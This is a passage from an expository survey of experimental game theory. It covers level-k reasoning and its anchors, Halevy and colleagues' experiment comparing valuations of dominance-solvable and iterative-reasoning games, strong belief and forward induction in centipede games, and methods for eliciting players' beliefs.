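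This result depends on excluding level 0. If higher levels could respond to level 0 too, every rationalizable action would be possible at every level under some anchor. In games like these, a choice can be evidence against a whole class of level-k models, whatever the anchor, without being evidence against RCBR.

### Whether to assume an anchor

The main argument for belief restrictions is that RCBR alone often predicts too little. It allows every number in Alaoui and Penta's 11–20 game, where a level-k model with an anchor of 20 predicts one number for each level. Level-k models also describe first-time play fairly well, and one of them did best in Fudenberg and colleagues' comparison. Liu and Ziegler add that level-k models, unlike equilibrium analysis, capture two patterns: auction bidders overlook that winning suggests they have overestimated the prize, and people exaggerate when they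 send messages that cost them nothing.

The anchor is an assumption about something nobody observes. On one common interpretation, level-0 players exist only in the minds of level-1 players, so experimenters can't check the anchor by observing them. Experimenters usually choose an anchor because it seems natural or fits the data, and a different anchor can assign the same subjects different levels, as Zhao's focal classification did. A good fit shows that people choose as if they held the assumed beliefs, but it is weak evidence about how many steps of reasoning they took, because a different anchor and a different number of steps can lead to the same choice.

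One way to rely less on the anchor is to make the level-k prediction only where the anchor doesn't affect it, as in the bottom row of the T/B table. Another is to drop the anchor. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) leaves the starting point unrestricted and places the bias in how players respond to their beliefs in every round of deletion. Kneeland's exclusion restriction lies in between. It allows any expectation about an irrational opponent's play, as long as that expectation stays the same when the opponent's payoffs change.

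All three of Liu and Ziegler's models also assume that each player thinks she reasons further than her opponent. Someone playing against a chess champion presumably doesn't believe this. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2025), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, designed an experiment to find players whose beliefs violate this restriction.

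## An experiment on whether beliefs follow the level-k pattern

A player can be sure that her opponent is rational and still have no idea what he will do. Halevy and colleagues looked for such players, whom level-k models rule out at level 2 or above. Choices alone seldom identify them, so the participants chose an action in each game and then put a money value on playing it.

### Two games with different values

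The participant is Player 1 and picks a row, and her opponent picks a column. Each cell lists her payoff first, in Canadian dollars. This is the dominance-solvable game, or DS:

| DS | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
| **b** | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| **c** | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

Action A pays Player 2 more than B or C in every row. A Player 1 who is certain that Player 2 is rational expects A, chooses c and values the game at exactly 12. She doesn't need to know how far he reasons.

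The second game is the iterative-reasoning game, or IR:

| IR | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| **b** | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| **c** | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| **d** | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

As explained below, a level-1 Player 1 chooses a or b, and a level-1 Player 2 chooses C. Player 2's best response to a is B, to b is C, and to any mixture of a and b is B or C. Player 1's best response to any mixture of B and C is a or b. So at every level from 1 up, Player 1 chooses a or b and Player 2 chooses B or C.

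A Player 1 at level 2 or above is therefore certain that her opponent will choose B or C. If she gives B probability *p*, her expected payoff is 12*p* + 13(1 − *p*) = 13 − *p* from action a and 14*p* from action b. Her best expected payoff is lowest at *p* = 13/15, where both actions give 182/15, or about 12.13. Most level-k types should expect a payoff well above this minimum. With a random level 0, a level-2 player expects C and a payoff of 13, and a level-3 player expects B and a payoff of 14.

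A level-k player at level 2 or above should value IR above DS. This holds whatever her attitude to risk, because playing a yields at least 12 against both B and C, and playing b yields 14 if she is certain that her opponent will play B. Nash equilibrium gives the same ranking, with an expected payoff of 182/15 in IR and 12 in DS.

Belief in rationality alone doesn't imply this ranking. Each of Player 2's actions in IR is a best response to one of Player 1's actions (A to c, B to a, C to b and D to d), so a Player 1 who knows only that Player 2 is rational may expect any of them. If she thinks all four are equally likely, her best action is a, which is worth 9, and she should prefer DS. Further orders of rationality don't narrow what she can expect. Player 1's best response to A is d and her best response to D is c, so A, D, c and d justify one another, just as a, b, B and C do, and all eight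 actions survive every round of deletion. A participant who values DS at least as highly as IR therefore violates the level-k restriction but not RCBR.

Very little uncertainty may be enough to reverse the ranking. If Player 1 thinks B is much more likely than C, a chance of just over 1 percent that Player 2 will choose A can lower the value of IR to 12.

### A more permissive anchor

Different anchors could lead to different actions, so Halevy and colleagues tried to allow for as many anchors as they could. They start the chain at level 1, with a player who looks only at her own payoffs and ignores her opponent. She might choose the action with the highest possible payoff or the highest average payoff, or follow any other rule that favours larger payoffs. To find out which actions she could choose, one sorts each action's payoffs from highest to lowest. She won't choose an action if another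 action's sorted payoffs are at least as high in every place and higher in at least one.

In IR, Player 1's action a has the sorted payoffs 13, 12, 11, 0, which rules out c (12, 11, 10, 0) and d (13, 8, 6, 0), but not b, which has a highest payoff of 14. Player 2's action C has 16, 12, 10, 0, which rules out all his other actions. So level 1 chooses a or b as Player 1 and C as Player 2. The usual level-1 player, who responds to random play, is a special case because she chooses the action with the highest average payoff.

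A player at level 2 or above may hold any belief about which lower levels she faces and about their attitudes to risk. She may also think that her opponent might choose at random. If she gives this a probability of 30 percent, action a in IR is worth at least 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 9 = 11.1, and action c in DS is worth 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 6.67 = 10.4. The possibility of random play lowers both values, but IR stays ahead of action c in DS whatever the probability.

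### Putting a price on a game

In the second part of the experiment, each participant went through lists of choices between a sure amount and playing a game with the action she had already picked. The sure amount rose from $8 to $14 in steps of 25 cents. The line at which she switched to the sure amount shows roughly what the game was worth to her. The computer drew one line from one list at random and paid her according to her choice there.

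These values also measure confidence. A participant who thinks there is a 40 percent chance of A in DS, and that B and C are equally likely otherwise, should still choose c. But if she is risk-neutral, the game is worth only $7.20 to her, compared with $12 for someone certain of A. Since c never pays more than $12, only someone certain or nearly certain of A will value the game that highly. Halevy and colleagues therefore counted participants who chose c and valued DS at $12 or $12.25 as believing that their opponent was rational.

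Two more games served as controls. Player 1's payoffs in them are the same as in DS, and only Player 2's payoffs differ.

| Player 2's payoffs against a, b and c | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS | 6, 15, 10 | 3, 8, 9 | 4, 13, 9 |
| Mixed-strategy control | 6, 16, 9 | 10, 3, 8 | 8, 10, 10 |
| Nash-equilibrium control | 13, 5, 10 | 14, 3, 9 | 6, 16, 9 |

Neither control game has a dominated action, so belief in rationality doesn't help Player 1 predict her opponent. Like IR, the first has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies. The second has the same equilibrium as DS, c with A. A participant who simply likes small tables, or likes games where each player has one equilibrium action, should value one or both of these games highly too.

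The main experiment took place online in April 2020, during the pandemic lockdown, with 235 students at the University of Toronto. Each participant played every game against two possible opponents, an undergraduate from any discipline and a Ph.D. student in economics who had taken relevant advanced courses. The opponents had made their choices against others from their own group, in earlier sessions with only nine people. Because those choices were already final, participants had no reason to wonder how an opponent would interpret their decisions.

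Nine people are enough to determine payments but too few to show how undergraduates or Ph.D. students usually play these games, so the experiment can't show whether participants who found their opponents unpredictable were right.

Participants had to spend at least ten minutes on each set of instructions and at least three minutes on each game against each opponent. They also answered 14 quiz questions and could write notes on their reasoning, which they saw again when they valued the games. One participant wrote, "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum" (Halevy and colleagues, 2021 version).

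### How participants ranked the games

In DS, about 76 percent of choices were c, the action that belief in rationality requires. Participants chose c two to three times as often in DS as in the control games, although their own payoffs were identical, so most of them looked at Player 2's payoffs. A level-1 player never chooses c in DS, because a has better sorted payoffs. Halevy and colleagues therefore restricted their main analysis to choices of c, and dropped values higher than the chosen action could pay. Each participant made two choices, and this left 343 of the 470.

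In IR, 71 percent of these 343 choices were a, and 11 percent were b. The other 64 choices (19 percent) were c or d, which no level in the model would choose. The values contradict the model more often, in more than half of cases.

| Choices included | IR valued higher | DS valued at least as highly | Share against the level-k prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 154 | 189 | 55% |
| Values in the control games consistent with best responses | 135 | 156 | 54% |
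| Without a possible taste for single-action equilibria | 138 | 130 | 49% |
| Without equal values for all three small games | 107 | 106 | 50% |
| Opponent believed rational | 72 | 125 | 64% |

The result doesn't depend on the exclusions. In the 2021 version, Halevy and colleagues reported all 470 choices, and in 258 of them, again 55 percent, participants ranked DS at least as high as IR.

The 64 percent in the bottom row is the most direct answer to the experiment's question. These participants were confident that their opponent would avoid dominated actions, but most of them still didn't expect more than $12 in IR. Part of the difference from the other rows arises because selecting people who put the highest sensible value on DS leaves more room for IR to come out lower. Among the 146 choices in the main sample that valued DS below $12, only 44 percent ranked it at least as high as IR.

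The participants' notes fit the idea that predictability mattered. When confident participants wrote notes on IR, they ranked IR higher in 42 percent of choices if the note indicated that the opponent was predictable there, compared with 26 percent if it didn't. The pattern was reversed for notes on DS, where participants ranked IR higher in 30 percent of choices if they described the opponent as predictable, compared with 47 percent otherwise. With only 50 to 60 notes in each group, these differences are suggestive at best.

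### Undergraduates and Ph.D. students

If people have trouble following an opponent's reasoning because they think he is smarter than they are, they should have more trouble with a Ph.D. student in economics than with an undergraduate. Halevy and colleagues could make this comparison for 144 participants who met their criteria against both opponents.

| | IR higher against the undergraduate | DS at least as high against the undergraduate |
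|---|---|---|
| **IR higher against the Ph.D. student** | 46 (32%) | 23 (16%) |
| **DS at least as high against the Ph.D. student** | 18 (12.5%) | 57 (40%) |

About 72 percent of participants ranked the games the same way against both opponents. Among the rest, five more people followed the level-k prediction only against the Ph.D. student than only against the undergraduate. That difference could easily be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that a cleverer opponent is harder to predict.

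The values show the same pattern. Halevy and colleagues had expected DS to become relatively more attractive against a Ph.D. student. Among participants who ranked DS at least as high against both opponents, IR gained value relative to DS instead, by about 46 cents in a regression in the 2021 version, which they called surprising. Participants also weren't more likely to believe that a Ph.D. student was rational. In the main analysis, 91 met the test for that belief, compared with 106 for an undergraduate.

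So the experiment supports the claim in the paper's title less well than the broader claim that many people believe their opponent is rational but don't forecast his choice in the way that level-k models require. Participants might have such beliefs because they think their opponent is smarter than they are, or because they think people are hard to predict in a complicated game.

### Other reasons to prefer the dominance-solvable game

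IR has four actions for each player and DS has three, so people may have valued DS more because it is smaller. The control game results make it unlikely that size is the full explanation. In the 2021 version, participants who ranked DS at least as high as IR valued the two control games about the same as everyone else did. Those who also believed their opponent was rational valued DS far above the control games, but valued IR about the same as the control games. If they had mainly disliked the larger game, they should have valued IR below DS and the control games, which are also small. People may still like games in which the answer is obvious, whether or not they could predict their opponent's choice in IR.

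The sure amounts rise in steps of 25 cents, so the experiment can miss small differences in how participants value the games. Someone who values DS at $12 and IR at $12.13 may choose both games over $12 and choose $12.25 over both games. She would seem to value them equally, which counts against level-k reasoning even though her beliefs fit it. Halevy and colleagues found 29 cases in the main sample where a participant's choices put the value of both games at exactly $12.25. Reclassifying all 29 as consistent with level-k reasoning would lower the share of cases that contradict the prediction from 55 to 47 percent. All 29 come from the group that believed the opponent was rational, where the share would fall from 64 to 49 percent. This correction is probably too large, because a risk-neutral participant with level-k beliefs would show such a tie only if she gave B a probability between 75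 and 87.5 percent.

Carelessness is a bigger concern. The 2021 version says that online data may be noisier than laboratory data but that there is no reason to expect a systematic bias. In this test, though, noise biases the results against the model. The model predicts that everyone will rank IR higher, so a mistake can turn a success for the model into a failure. A mistake can do the reverse only for people whose beliefs are outside the model. Suppose a participant values DS correctly at $12 and then picks a line in the IR list at random. Of the 25 possible values, 17 are $12 or less, so she would contradict the model 68 percent of the time, close to the 64 percent the experimenters observed.

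The comparison between the two opponents is the best evidence that the values weren't just noise. About 72 percent of participants' rankings matched across the two opponents, whereas only about 50 percent would have matched if the rankings had been unrelated. Many participants therefore had a stable reason for their ranking, but the exact share of people outside the level-k model is uncertain.

Some people are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike bets with unknown odds and judge them by the worst case. A level-k player with an extreme form of this attitude would value IR at the 12 that action a pays against B, the same as DS. Halevy and colleagues reply that she would also have to put the lowest possible value, $8, on both control games, where every action might pay nothing, and that only one choice in the data fits that description. Even this extreme attitude can produce only a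 tie, because it can't make a player who is certain of B or C value IR below 12.

The experiment's payment method could have hidden some ambiguity aversion. Halevy's *Research*, a list of his papers with abstracts, describes an experiment with Aurelien Baillon and Chen Li in which about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated all their decisions as one problem. When only one randomly drawn decision is paid, the draw can act as a hedge and make such subjects appear neutral to ambiguity. But this hedge would have hidden ambiguity aversion in both the IR list and the control lists, so it doesn't rescue ambiguity aversion as an explanation. Another paper on the list, written with David Freeman and Kneeland, found that people choose a risky lottery over a sure payment more often when the choice is part of a list. For participants certain of A, DS is a sure 12 and IR is the gamble, so lists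 that encourage gambling would make level-k reasoning look more common than it is.

**A change of level between games.** A participant's level might differ between DS and IR. Halevy and colleagues note that most such changes wouldn't matter, because every level from 2 up should value IR above 12 and no level-k player who chooses c in DS should value DS above 12. The exception is someone who reasons strategically in DS but drops to level 1 in IR. They consider this unlikely because no study they know of has found rational players dropping to level 0, and because Alaoui and Penta's cost-benefit model predicts at least as many steps of reasoning in IR as in DS.

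This reply is the least convincing of the four. A drop from level 2 to level 1 is enough to reverse the ranking, and Georganas and colleagues found that most people's levels differed between the two families of games they studied. The cost-benefit prediction also depends on a step of reasoning taking the same effort in both games, and noticing a dominant column in a small table is probably much easier than tracing best responses through a four-by-four one. A participant who gave up on IR and chose the row with the highest average would pick a, as 71 percent did, and might value it at around 9. Her values would match those of someone who tried and failed to forecast her opponent's choice.

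Halevy and colleagues' anchor also fails to cover one simple model of the opponent. Player 2's sorted payoffs are 16, 12, 7, 0 from A and 16, 12, 10, 0 from C, and the anchor rules out A because 7 is less than 10. But a participant might think that her opponent goes for the largest number and doesn't care which of the two 16s he picks. If she therefore expects A and C with equal probability, her best action is c, worth 10.50, and she should prefer DS even though she has a definite model of him. Cutting Player 2's payoff for answering c with A from 16 to 12 would remove the tie. A would still be his best response to c, so every action would remain rationalizable.

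## Sequential games, where beliefs are revised during play

Halevy and colleagues' participants formed a belief about each opponent and never learned anything that could contradict it, but players who take turns may see a move they had ruled out. For example, Ann may be certain that Bob will end a game at his first chance and then see him continue. To judge whether her next choice is rational, a theorist needs to know what she believes at that point, as well as what she believed at the start.

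The usual example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Ann and Bob take turns, and the player moving can take, which ends the game, or pass. The table shows a version with three moves.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ann passes at move 3 | 3 | 6 |

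Backward induction means reasoning from the last move to the first. Ann would take at move 3 because 4 is more than 3. Bob expects this, so he would take at move 2. Ann expects that, so she takes at move 1.

Theorists long thought that common belief in rationality implied this outcome. Dekel and Siniscalchi explain an objection that Philip Reny raised in 1992. Suppose Bob starts out certain that Ann is rational and will take at move 1, but she passes. At least one of his beliefs was wrong, and he may conclude that Ann isn't rational. He can then expect her to pass at move 3 as well, so he passes in the hope of getting 6. If Ann foresees this, she passes at move 1 and takes at move 3. Both players are rational, and at the start each believed that the other was rational, that the other believed this, and so on, yet they don't follow backward induction.

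### Strong belief in rationality

In a sequential game, a strategy is a plan for every move a player might face. A player is rational if her strategy is optimal, given her beliefs at the time, at every point the game can reach if she follows it. She updates her beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability until something happens that she had given probability 0. She may then adopt any belief that fits what she has seen, and updates it the same way until the next such surprise.

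Strong belief, introduced independently by Robert Stalnaker and by Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi (in 2002), limits what a player may conclude from an opponent's unexpected move. Bob strongly believes that Ann is rational if he is certain of it at the start and remains certain at every later point that Ann could have reached by playing rationally, so he may give up the belief only when her moves contradict it.

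In the three-move game, Ann can rationally pass at move 1, because passing is her best choice if she thinks the probability that Bob will pass is above one third. If Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he therefore still believes it after she passes. He expects her to take at move 3, so he takes at move 2. If Ann is certain that he will, she takes at move 1.

Below, a strongly 2-rational player is rational and strongly believes that the other player is rational. A strongly 3-rational player also strongly believes that the other player is strongly 2-rational, and so on.

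The matching deletion procedure is extensive-form rationalizability, which Pearce also introduced in 1984. A strategy survives a round if it is optimal at every point it reaches, under beliefs that include only the opponent's surviving strategies as long as his moves are consistent with them. Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that the strategies surviving *m* rounds are exactly those that strongly *m*-rational players can choose, provided that players may hold any beliefs. In games without ties where players move one at a time, the procedure leads to the backward-induction outcome.

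The procedure also captures forward induction, which means inferring from a past move what a player intends to do next. In this example from Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2021), in *The implications of finite-order reasoning*, Ann can stay out and get 3, or enter. If she enters, she and Bob choose simultaneously, with Ann's payoff listed first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
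| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

1. Entering and then choosing D gives Ann at most 2, so a rational Ann never plans it.
2. If Bob sees Ann enter and still believes that she is rational, he expects U and chooses L.
3. If Ann is certain of this, she enters, chooses U and gets 4.

By this count, a player who stays out is at most strongly 2-rational. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) reports an experiment with 230 people, with predictions that follow the same three rounds. Only 2 percent of first movers' choices were dominated, and second movers made the choice that forward induction predicts 78 percent of the time. But first movers stayed out 62 percent of the time and followed the forward-induction plan only 36 percent of the time. An experimenter who counts rounds would conclude that most first movers are at most strongly 2-rational.

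### Why counting rounds can mislead

Brandenburger and colleagues show that this conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose everybody understands that Bob always goes for his best outcome by choosing R. Every rational Ann then stays out. If she enters anyway, Bob sees a move that no rational Ann would make, given the beliefs she could hold. Strong belief in her rationality then places no limit on what he thinks, so he can expect D and choose R. Ann's staying out and Bob's choosing R are therefore consistent with strong *m*-rationality for every *m*, although R fails in round 2 and staying out fails in round 3.

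The result depends on which beliefs the players can hold, and limiting Ann's beliefs gives Bob more freedom in his. If Ann could have expected L, Bob would have a rational explanation for her entry and would have to accept it. When everybody knows that she expects R, he has no such explanation and may think that she made a mistake.

This can't happen in a simultaneous game, where each player has just one belief. If Bob is certain that Ann is rational and expects R, he is certain that she is rational. Any choice that is *m*-rational under a belief restriction is therefore *m*-rational without it, and it survives *m* rounds of deletion. Strong belief doesn't have this property. Once Ann has entered, she can't be both rational and expecting R, so strongly believing that she is both requires nothing of Bob. She can still be rational, and strongly believing that she is rational requires him to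 expect U.

To find everything that strong *m*-rationality allows under some restriction, Brandenburger and colleagues define best response sequences. The first step selects a collection of beliefs for each player and keeps every strategy that is optimal under one of them. Each later step keeps some of the remaining strategies, subject to two conditions:

- Each strategy kept must be optimal under a belief that strongly believes in all of the opponent's earlier sets, not only the latest one.
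- If a strategy is kept because it is optimal under some belief, every other strategy that is optimal under that belief must be kept too.

Ordinary deletion is the special case that always keeps as much as possible. Other sequences start with fewer beliefs and may end with strategies that ordinary deletion removes. Except in games with certain kinds of ties, a strongly *m*-rational player can choose a strategy under some belief restriction exactly when that strategy is in the final set of some *m*-step sequence.

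### What an experimenter would misread

In the game with the outside option, every undominated strategy passes this test at every order, so choices can refute little other than rationality. The centipede game is more informative because the two roles differ.

Counting rounds is misleading for Bob. Suppose everybody in the three-move game understands that Bob takes at his first chance. Every rational Ann then takes at move 1. If Ann passes anyway, Bob may expect her to pass again and therefore pass himself.

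The count is right for Ann. Suppose she is strongly 3-rational and passes at move 1. Then passing is consistent with her being rational, so if Bob strongly believes she is rational, he must expect her to take at move 3, and he takes at move 2. Ann is certain of this, so she should have taken at move 1. No restriction on beliefs can make a strongly 3-rational Ann pass, because any restriction that makes passing rational for her also lets Bob explain her pass as rational.

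Brandenburger and colleagues prove the result for centipede games of any length. The table applies it to games with four and six moves, where Bob moves last.

| Plan | Rounds survived, four moves | Rounds survived, six moves | Highest order the plan really allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | All | All | Any |
| Ann takes at move 3 | 3 | 5 | Same as rounds |
| Ann takes at move 5 | – | 3 | Same as rounds |
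| Ann never takes | 1 | 1 | Same as rounds |
| Bob takes at move 2 | All | All | Any |
| Bob takes at move 4 | 2 | 4 | Any |
| Bob takes at move 6 | – | 2 | Any |
| Bob never takes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Bob who waits until move 6 would get a bound of 2, but his choice doesn't limit his order at all.

A similar error can arise when two people play the prisoner's dilemma three times. In each period, both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better in that period by defecting, whatever the other does. Deletion removes cooperation first in period 3, then in period 2, then in period 1. Suppose Ann defects in period 1, sees Bob cooperate, cooperates in period 2, and plans to defect in period 3. Her plan survives only one round of deletion, but it is consistent with every order of rationality. She may have been certain that Bob would defect, and been surprised when he cooperated.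 She can then believe that he will cooperate in period 2, and again in period 3 if she cooperates in period 2, so she expects to gain by defecting in period 3.

Ann's choice would refute strong 2-rationality only if she would also have cooperated in period 2 had Bob defected in period 1. The experimenter can't observe this in ordinary play, which shows only Ann's response to the choice Bob actually made. To find out, the experimenter would have to ask Ann for her whole plan in advance, which is called the strategy method.

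### Centipede experiments

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) ran the first centipede experiment in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) describes the four-move version. If Ann takes at move 1, she gets 40 cents and Bob gets 10. If she passes and Bob takes at move 2, he gets 80 cents and she gets 20. Both amounts double with each further pass. Each subject played ten games, each against a different opponent. The data below come from McKelvey and Palfrey (2015), *Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games*.

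| Move | Four-move game: plays that reached it | Share taking | Six-move game: plays that reached it | Share taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ann) | 281 | 7% | 281 | 1% |
| 2 (Bob) | 261 | 38% | 279 | 6% |
| 3 (Ann) | 161 | 64% | 261 | 21% |
| 4 (Bob) | 57 | 75% | 205 | 53% |
| 5 (Ann) | – | – | 97 | 73% |
| 6 (Bob) | – | – | 26 | 85% |

The doubling payoffs rank the outcomes the same way as in the centipede games that Brandenburger and colleagues studied, so their result applies. If players care only about their own money, each of the 261 passes at move 1 of the four-move game refutes strong 4-rationality. In 57 plays Ann passed twice, which refutes even strong 2-rationality.

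Bob passed at move 2 in 161 plays of the four-move game, and counting rounds would put him at order 2 or below in all of them. He went on to pass at move 4 in only 14 of these plays, which is inconsistent with rationality. In the other 147, his choices are consistent with every order. The corresponding figure for the six-move game is 257 of 261.

This defence of Bob is logically sound but implausible for most of these subjects. It holds only if he was certain that Ann would take at move 1. A subject playing his tenth game had seen opponents pass at move 1 almost every time, so another pass can hardly have surprised him. He more likely passed because he thought Ann might well pass again, which means he doubted her rationality or thought she cared about something besides her own money. That conclusion depends on an assumption about his beliefs as well as on his observed choices.

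Passing was also a good decision for Ann. An Ann who passed at move 1 of the four-move game and planned to take at move 3 would have earned about 106 cents on average against the Bobs in this experiment, compared with 40 cents for taking at once. Her pass is inconsistent with high orders of belief in Bob's rationality, but consistent with an accurate forecast of what he would do.

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a different explanation in 1992. If subjects think there is a small chance that their opponent is an altruist, even selfish players have a reason to pass early, though they become more likely to take as the amounts grow. On this account, players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, and their passes need not be evidence against belief in rationality. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the study over ten rounds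 and found that play unravelled towards taking at once as subjects gained experience.

### Chess players

Chess players are used to reasoning backwards. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) found that 69 percent of highly ranked chess players took at move 1, as did every Grandmaster. Their game had six moves and started at $4 for Ann and $1 for Bob. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?*, a course text that reproduces their results, reports that 7.5 percent of students took at move 1. When students played against chess players, the outcomes moved closer to backward induction.

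As in simultaneous games, choosing the predicted action doesn't show that a player has a high order. A selfish, risk-neutral Ann who takes $4 at move 1 must think the chance that Bob will pass is below one in seven, since otherwise she could expect to do better by passing and then taking $16 at move 3 if he passes too. She may think so because she has worked through the whole game, or because she has heard that chess players grab the money. The students' behaviour fits the second kind of reason, because their expectations could change with the opponent while their skill didn't.

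*Checkmate*, by Levitt, List and Sadoff (2011), reports a very different result. In the centipede game, the world-class chess players behaved like students and almost never took at move 1. Many of them reasoned backwards correctly in Race to 100, in which players take turns adding a number to a running total and the one who reaches 100 wins. A player in a winning position in that game can win whatever her opponent does, so she needs no belief about his rationality. Players' performance in Race to 100 was not systematically related to their choices in the centipede game. Chess players who pass therefore don't seem to lack the ability to reason backwards. The difference between the two studies' results is easier to understand if the choice to pass depends on what players expect of one another.

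### Learning the opponent's level during play

In a sequential game, a level-k player who is certain that her opponent is exactly one level below her may see him make a move that no such player would make. *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form* (Lin and Palfrey, 2024) avoids this problem with the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model. Level-0 players choose at random at every move, and higher-level players start with the beliefs of the ordinary cognitive hierarchy model and revise them after every move they see.

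The revision can change a player's choice. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, suppose the average number of steps is 1.5. A level-2 Ann starts out believing there is a 40 percent chance that Bob is level 0 and a 60 percent chance that he is level 1. A level-1 Bob always passes at move 2 and takes at move 4, while a level-0 Bob passes half the time at each move. After Bob passes at move 2, Ann lowers her probability that he is level 0 to 25 percent. She then expects 150 cents on average from passing at move 3, so she takes the 160 cents available. Under her original belief, she would have expected 192 cents from passing and would have passed.

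A level-0 player might do anything, so players in this model never see a move they thought impossible, and strong belief has no surprises to apply to. The model also explains why Ann passes at move 1, which no belief restriction can reconcile with high orders of strong rationality. Players pass because they expect to meet opponents who choose at random. But the model fits McKelvey and Palfrey's data poorly if the average level is 1.5. Every player above level 0 then passes at the first two moves, so the model predicts that about 11 percent of choices at each will be to take. The actual shares were 7 and 38 percent.

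Lin and Palfrey's most distinctive prediction is that centipede games should last longer when players name in advance the move at which they would take than when they choose turn by turn. In a six-move game, a player naming a move in advance has four options, including never taking, so a level-0 player takes at her first opportunity a quarter of the time. In turn-by-turn play she does so half the time. Higher-level players respond to this difference. Lin and Palfrey checked the prediction against four centipede games that Bernardo García-Pola and colleagues had run both ways. Naming moves in advance made games last longer in the three where the model predicts a difference, and not in the fourth.

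Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*. Their 192 subjects played six centipede games in three ways: turn by turn, by naming a move in advance, and by giving a full plan with a choice for every one of their moves, including those that their own earlier choices would rule out. A full plan gives level 0 the same chance of taking at each move as turn-by-turn play, so the model predicts no difference between those two methods. On average, games ended at move 3.86 both in turn-by-turn play and with a full plan, and at move 4.00 when subjects named a move in advance, which was significantly later than with either alternative.

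The effect sizes didn't match the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues used a pilot with 16 people to choose three games where the model predicted a large effect and three where it predicted a small one. Compared with turn-by-turn play, naming a move lengthened games in the first group by 0.12 moves and in the second by 0.17. The model did better when they added random errors that become rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff, and it could then account for the relative sizes of the two effects.

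Full plans matched turn-by-turn play in five of the six games. This helps an experimenter test strong belief in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because she has to know what Ann would do after each of Bob's possible first moves. Asking for full plans takes more of the subjects' time but seems less likely to change their choices than asking for a shortened plan.

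## Asking players what they believe

In the T/B game, a Player 1 who picks T and expects either L or R may give R any probability up to two sevenths, and her choice doesn't show which. The obvious remedy is to ask her, which economists call belief elicitation. They usually pay subjects for accurate answers, since someone with nothing at stake may give the first number that comes to mind.

### Paying for an honest probability

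*Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, a survey by Schotter and Trevino (2013), traces the most common payment formula, the quadratic scoring rule, to a 1950 proposal for rewarding honest weather forecasts. Suppose a subject reports that R has probability *r*, and the full prize is 1. She earns 1 − (1 − *r*)² if Player 2 picks R and 1 − *r*² if he doesn't. If her true probability is *p*, reporting *r* lowers her average earnings by (*r* − *p*)², so she does best to report *p*.

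However, subjects lose almost nothing by slightly misreporting their beliefs. A subject who is 95 percent sure of something and reports 100 percent loses, on average, a quarter of 1 percent of the prize. Since belief here means probability 1, paying for accuracy is hardly better than observing choices at distinguishing belief from slight doubt.

Risk aversion also distorts the reports. A report of one half pays three quarters of the prize whatever happens, so risk-averse subjects move their reports towards one half. If a subject's utility is the square root of her earnings, she should report about 83 percent when she is 90 percent sure. A subject who is certain still reports 100 percent, because reporting the truth then carries no risk.

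Newer methods avoid this by rewarding subjects with chances of winning a fixed prize. The experimenter asks for the percentage *q* at which the subject would be indifferent between winning $20 if Player 2 picks R and winning $20 with a *q* percent chance. A computer then draws a percentage at random. If the draw is above *q*, she gets that chance of $20, and otherwise she gets the bet on R. If she overstates or understates *q*, she risks getting the worse of the two. Both options have the same prize, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

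A second-order belief is a belief about what the other player believes. To check a player's report of one, the experimenter needs something observable to compare it with. The usual solution is to ask Player 2 for his belief, ask Player 1 to predict his answer, and pay her if she is right. This works only if she expects him to answer honestly. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2001), in *Stated Second and First Order Beliefs and Decisions in Normal-Form Games*, asked players for their first- and second-order beliefs and varied whether the questions came before or after the choices.

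### How often people act on what they state

A rational player's choice should be a best response to the belief she states. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, tested this with 14 two-player games with three actions per player. Subjects failed to best respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Their stated beliefs also showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker used a statistical model that allowed for noise in both, and still rejected the hypothesis that the same underlying beliefs produced them.

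In *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, Rey-Biel got better results with ten games of the same size. Subjects best responded to their stated beliefs 67.2 percent of the time and chose the equilibrium action 70.2 percent of the time.

The table compares these results with others that Wolff and Folli (2024) collect in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* The last column corrects for luck by showing what share of choices would have to be deliberate best responses if all the others were random.

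| Games | Best responses to stated beliefs | Expected from random choice | Corrected for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, three actions | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| The same, with beliefs asked first | 59% | 33% | 39% |
| Rey-Biel, variable-sum games | 65% | 33% | 48% |
| Rey-Biel, constant-sum games | 69% | 33% | 54% |
| Wolff and Folli, four actions | 68% | 25% | 57% |
| Three studies of two-action games | 57–89% | 50% | 14–78% |

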